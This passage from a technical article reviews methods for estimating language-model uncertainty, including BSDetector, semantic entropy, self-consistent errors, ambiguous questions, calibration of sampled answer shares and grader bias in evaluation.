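BSDetector, a method by Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, keeps that level by adding the two signals. It first obtains the answer that the user will see. It then samples five more answers, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and compares each with the original:

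$$o_i = 0.8\, s_i + 0.2\, r_i$$

Here $s_i$ is high if an entailment model finds no contradiction, and $r_i$ is 1 if the answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The score includes $r_i$ because entailment models can be unreliable on one-word answers. The observed consistency, $O$, is the average of the $o_i$.

For the other signal, BSDetector asks the model two follow-up questions about whether its answer is correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "incorrect" as 0 and "I am not sure" as 0.5, and the average is $S$. Chen and Mueller chose these options because the model nearly always gave more than 90 when they asked for a number from 0 to 100. The final confidence is

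$$C = 0.7\, O + 0.3\, S$$

Suppose three of the five samples match the original answer exactly and the other two contradict it, each with $s_i = 0.05$. Then $O$ is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.04)/5 = 0.62. If the model replies "correct" to one follow-up question and "I am not sure" to the other, $S$ is 0.75 and the final confidence is 0.66.

BSDetector's sum is most useful when all the samples agree, because semantic entropy is then always zero, while the sum can still range from 0.7 to 1 depending on the follow-up replies. This matters for models like GPT-5.4, whose wrong answers often form a single cluster. BSDetector takes eight requests per question.

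Chen and Mueller tested BSDetector on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with four question sets on arithmetic, common sense and trivia. BSDetector had a higher AUROC than the follow-up questions alone, sampling alone or, for GPT-3, token probabilities. The version with sampling alone also lacked the step-by-step prompt and the exact match, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adding the model's own judgment.

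More recent evidence is also indirect. Zhang and colleagues' confidence-weighted vote with GPT-4.1 nano beat a plain vote, but their test measured which answer won rather than how well the score identified mistakes. Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods, including verbalized confidence, on 11 models and found that most gave similar scores to answers with different meanings. This suggests that gains from weighting will be limited, because similar weights do little to favor the right answer over wrong ones.

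Several measures of agreement can be combined without extra sampling, because they can all use the same samples. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) combines semantic entropy, graph measures and kernel entropy, all computed from 20 answers, into one confidence score. The BEACON detector also improved on semantic entropy alone by combining many signals, so its gain doesn't show how much stated confidence contributes.

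## When agreement among answers misleads

Methods based on repeated sampling treat disagreement in meaning as a sign of error and agreement as a sign that the answer is right. The argument has three premises:

1. The question has only one right answer.
2. A model that can answer it gives the right answer in nearly every sample.
3. A model that can't answer it gives different wrong answers in different samples.

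Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because it points to a right answer only if wrong answers scatter.

Every combination of agreement and correctness occurs in real cases. The table's questions about fado and the stard10 protein are from Farquhar and colleagues, who put them to Llama 2 70B Chat. The question about the English Civil War is from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026). The gene question paraphrases a task in *When Stability Fails* (2026), in which three models had to select genes from a table of results using a statistical cut-off.

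| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers agree | "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" The model says Portugal each time. | "Which genes in this table meet the cut-off?" Some models return the same wrong selection each time. |
| Answers differ | "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model may say Royalists or Parliamentarians. | "What is the function of the stard10 protein?" The model gives it a different role each time. |

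Semantic entropy gives the right signal for fado and stard10, but it would fail to flag the wrong genes and would wrongly flag the Civil War answers.

### Wrong answers that agree

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't catch consistent errors. They built it to detect confabulations, and they name other failures that can look similar, such as misconceptions learned from training data and systematic mistakes in reasoning. They counted every kind of mistake in their tests, so they took the method's good results as evidence that confabulations were a main source of error in the models of the time.

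In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the kind of error affects detection. They compared each wrong answer with 15 more samples and called the error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They then tested how well each score separated right answers from errors that varied and, separately, from self-consistent errors. The table shows AUROC averaged over four open models and two question sets.

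| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because it is zero whenever all the sampled answers agree in meaning, and no right answer can score lower. P(True) does better because it uses the model's judgment of the answer instead of agreement among answers.

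When a test includes both self-consistent errors and errors that vary, its AUROC is roughly the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each is. Semantic entropy scores about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors are self-consistent and about 0.63 if three-fifths are. Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. This shift may partly explain why semantic entropy did worse in recent tests than in 2024.

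Closed models also repeat their mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes data from 53 participants in a graduate course, who sampled models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was slightly more accurate overall, and its majority answer was wrong in only 36% of its high-agreement cases.

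The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record exact model versions, but a smaller rerun with fixed versions also found higher agreement without higher accuracy. Some of the agreement was on the option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1's majority choice stayed the same on only 56% of 48 questions.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to investigate why wrong samples agree. For each question, they estimated how often the model gave each wrong answer in other participants' runs, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. When the majority answer was wrong, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among samples on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all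 of the agreement. This suggests that the models mostly tend toward one particular wrong answer to each question. Taking more samples then doesn't help, because it only makes that answer's lead clearer.

Missing information can also make agreement misleading. If a company counts customers as active only after two purchases, a model that doesn't know this might count everyone with an account and give the same wrong total every time. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that depend on such definitions. Disagreement across ten samples had an AUROC of 0.616, and stated confidence was about the same, at 0.617.

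### Checking with another model

A second model can expose many of the first model's errors by disagreeing, but its agreement is not independent confirmation. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about five expected by chance. The results are compatible because Tan and colleagues' figure also covers questions that the second model got right.

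Tan and colleagues also ran the first model's answers through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations to detect errors. With Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B. Second models with only 3 billion parameters reached 0.81. Only the second model has to be open, so this approach could work for closed models if the user has enough answers marked right or wrong to train the probe.

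### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Post-training narrows a model's range of answers, and reasoning seems to narrow the range of its errors further. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off, because separate reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ in size and training. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode.

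Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ is the number of those that give the answer $a$. If four of five wrong answers are 15 and the other is 18, then $C = (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6$. The table gives average values for three of the five problem sets.

| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
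|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The chance of a match rose with reasoning in all ten pairings of a model and a problem set, although many of the individual differences are uncertain. Nine pairings had enough problems on which both modes made at least two errors, and the increase remained in all nine when only those problems were counted. The increase therefore does not occur only because the problems left unsolved with reasoning are harder.

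Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. A user therefore sees fewer errors with reasoning on, but the wrong answers that remain are more likely to agree with one another. Weighting the votes by confidence did not improve significantly on a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and problem set.

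Althoubi's experiment isolates the effect of generating a reasoning trace, not of training a model to reason. Althoubi cites a 2026 study of such training by Saha and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made a model continue its reasoning in less varied ways.

### Right answers that differ

The assumption that a question has one right answer is also often false. Goloburda and colleagues tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked information needed to answer it, such as which region of India it was about. For the incomplete questions, they counted a reply as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer.

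The table shows how well three scores ranked the replies of five models, including GPT-4.1. A value of 0 means the ranking was no better than random, and 1 means it was perfect.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

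The models looked too uncertain on questions with several right answers. Stated confidence fell most on average, although it had handled such questions better than log-probability in Lin and colleagues' experiment with fine-tuned GPT-3. The drop varied by model, and GPT-4.1's stated confidence remained competitive.

Incomplete questions had the opposite effect. The models usually picked one interpretation and kept to it, so their answers agreed and their uncertainty looked low. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification in 539 questions. The prompt probably contributed to this, since it told the models to provide only the answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 52% of the models' attempted answers to underspecified questions were wrong, and only 5.7% stated an assumption or noted the missing context.

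Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, describes similar failures in everyday use. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and manually checked the replies to 22 of the questions. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current. Repeated samples taken on one day could agree on either mistake. Daily questioning can reveal changes that such samples miss, but an answer may also change because the model was updated or new information appeared, so these changes don't measure the model's uncertainty at any one time.

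Disagreement among a model's answers can't on its own show whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks knowledge. Suppose half of experts answer A and half answer B because they interpret a question differently. A model that splits its answers evenly between A and B matches the experts exactly. Another model may split evenly on a question to which every expert answers A. Both models have a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why existing uncertainty measures work on unambiguous questions and get worse on ambiguous ones.

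*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) confirmed this on real questions. One asks what mixing up the letters of a word is called, and both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers. On clear questions, the error rate rose with semantic entropy, but on ambiguous ones it was similar at low and high entropy. Giving an error predictor labels for which questions were ambiguous improved its results, even on TriviaQA, where a language model had labeled about 16% of the questions as ambiguous.

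Finding the ambiguous questions is harder. Semantic entropy from Llama 3.1 8B identified them in AmbigQA, a set of naturally ambiguous questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54. Using the model's activations raised this to 0.73, but users of closed models can't see those.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Users of closed models can instead clarify the question and sample again. If $r$ is an interpretation of the question and $A$ is the answer, the entropy splits into two parts:

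$$H(A) = I(A; r) + \sum_r p(r)\,H(A \mid r)$$

The term $I(A;r)$ is the uncertainty that clarification removes, and the sum is the uncertainty that remains on average. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Georgia answers Tbilisi, Batumi, Atlanta and Savannah equally often, so the entropy is 1.39 nats. If specifying the country leaves an even split between Tbilisi and Batumi, and specifying the state leaves an even split between Atlanta and Savannah, then clarification removes 0.69 nats, and the other 0.69 nats reflect the model's ignorance.

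*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) has a second model read the conflicting answers and decide whether the cause is an unclear question, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the questions greatly reduced uncertainty when the second model had identified ambiguity as the cause, but had little effect when it had identified missing knowledge. The method needs only text, but it can't detect an ambiguity if the first model always chooses the same interpretation.

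*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) addresses that problem by estimating ambiguity from the possible interpretations of the question, without sampling any answers. This requires less computation and prevents gaps in the answering model's knowledge from affecting the estimate. A service could check for ambiguity first, ask the user to clarify if necessary, and only then sample answers.

### When a share of answers is a probability

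Nakkiran and colleagues define a model's semantic confidence as the probability of the most common meaning among its answers. If seven of ten sampled answers have the same meaning, this confidence is about 70%. They investigate when it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

Their main theorem says that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based only on its semantic confidence can reduce its training loss on those questions. The model in their earlier example, with 70% confidence but 60% accuracy, could multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by 6/7 and that of every other answer by 4/3, which would change the 70–30 split to 60–40. The part of the average loss that depends on this split would fall from

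$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

to 0.673 nats.

The model has to make this adjustment from the first token, so it must be able to predict its own answers before it starts writing. It can plausibly do this for a simple factual question but not for a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly, and that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning could each break this calibration.

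They tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, using open models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Base models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, training on example replies preserved calibration fairly well, but further training on pairs of better and worse replies made it much worse.

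Reasoning made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics by leaving them underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right even though many samples disagreed with it. This contradicts the premise that a model which can solve a problem gives the right answer in nearly every sample. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on grade-school problems but overconfident on harder ones, so no single correction would suit both levels of difficulty.

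The strongest closed models are post-trained and usually reason before they answer, so the theory does not justify treating their answer shares as probabilities. GPT-4.1's average agreement on GPQA was 0.89, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. Reasoning does not always make calibration worse. In Ding's data, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.30 to 0.22. To learn how often their model is right when 70% of its answers agree, users need to test it on questions with known answers that resemble the ones they plan to ask.

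### Grading errors that flatter a score

Even a test with an answer key can mislead if the key is wrong. Ding reports a GPQA question for which the keyed answer is B, but GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered D. The models may share a mistake, or the key may be wrong, in which case the test would count a justified consensus as a confident error.

For open-ended answers, researchers often use a language model as the grader. Goloburda and colleagues checked GPT-5's grades against a person's and found at least 98% agreement for each type of question. Using several graders helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The ten therefore provide about as much information as

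$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} = 3.5$$

independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

Grading errors are especially misleading when they depend on something that also affects the confidence score, such as length. Suppose a model gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers, and half of each group is long. A score based only on length, with higher confidence for short answers, has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the grader wrongly rejects 10 of the 40 long right answers because their extra words don't match the reference. The answers graded right are now 40 short and 30 long, and those graded wrong are 10 short and 20 long. The AUROC of the same score rises to 0.62, although the score still carries no information about which answers are right.

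Althoubi credits Santilli and colleagues (2025) with proving that this shared length bias distorts the AUROC ranking of confidence scores. Semantic entropy can be affected too, because longer answers tend to form more clusters. Researchers graded answers by word overlap in several of the studies described earlier, including the 2023 tests of semantic entropy and the 2025 tests of nearest neighbor entropy, so the same bias may have distorted those results.

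Althoubi avoided the problem by using questions whose answers were numbers or option letters and requiring an exact match. For free-form answers, researchers can have people grade a sample of short and long answers and check whether the automatic grader makes more mistakes on one group than the other.
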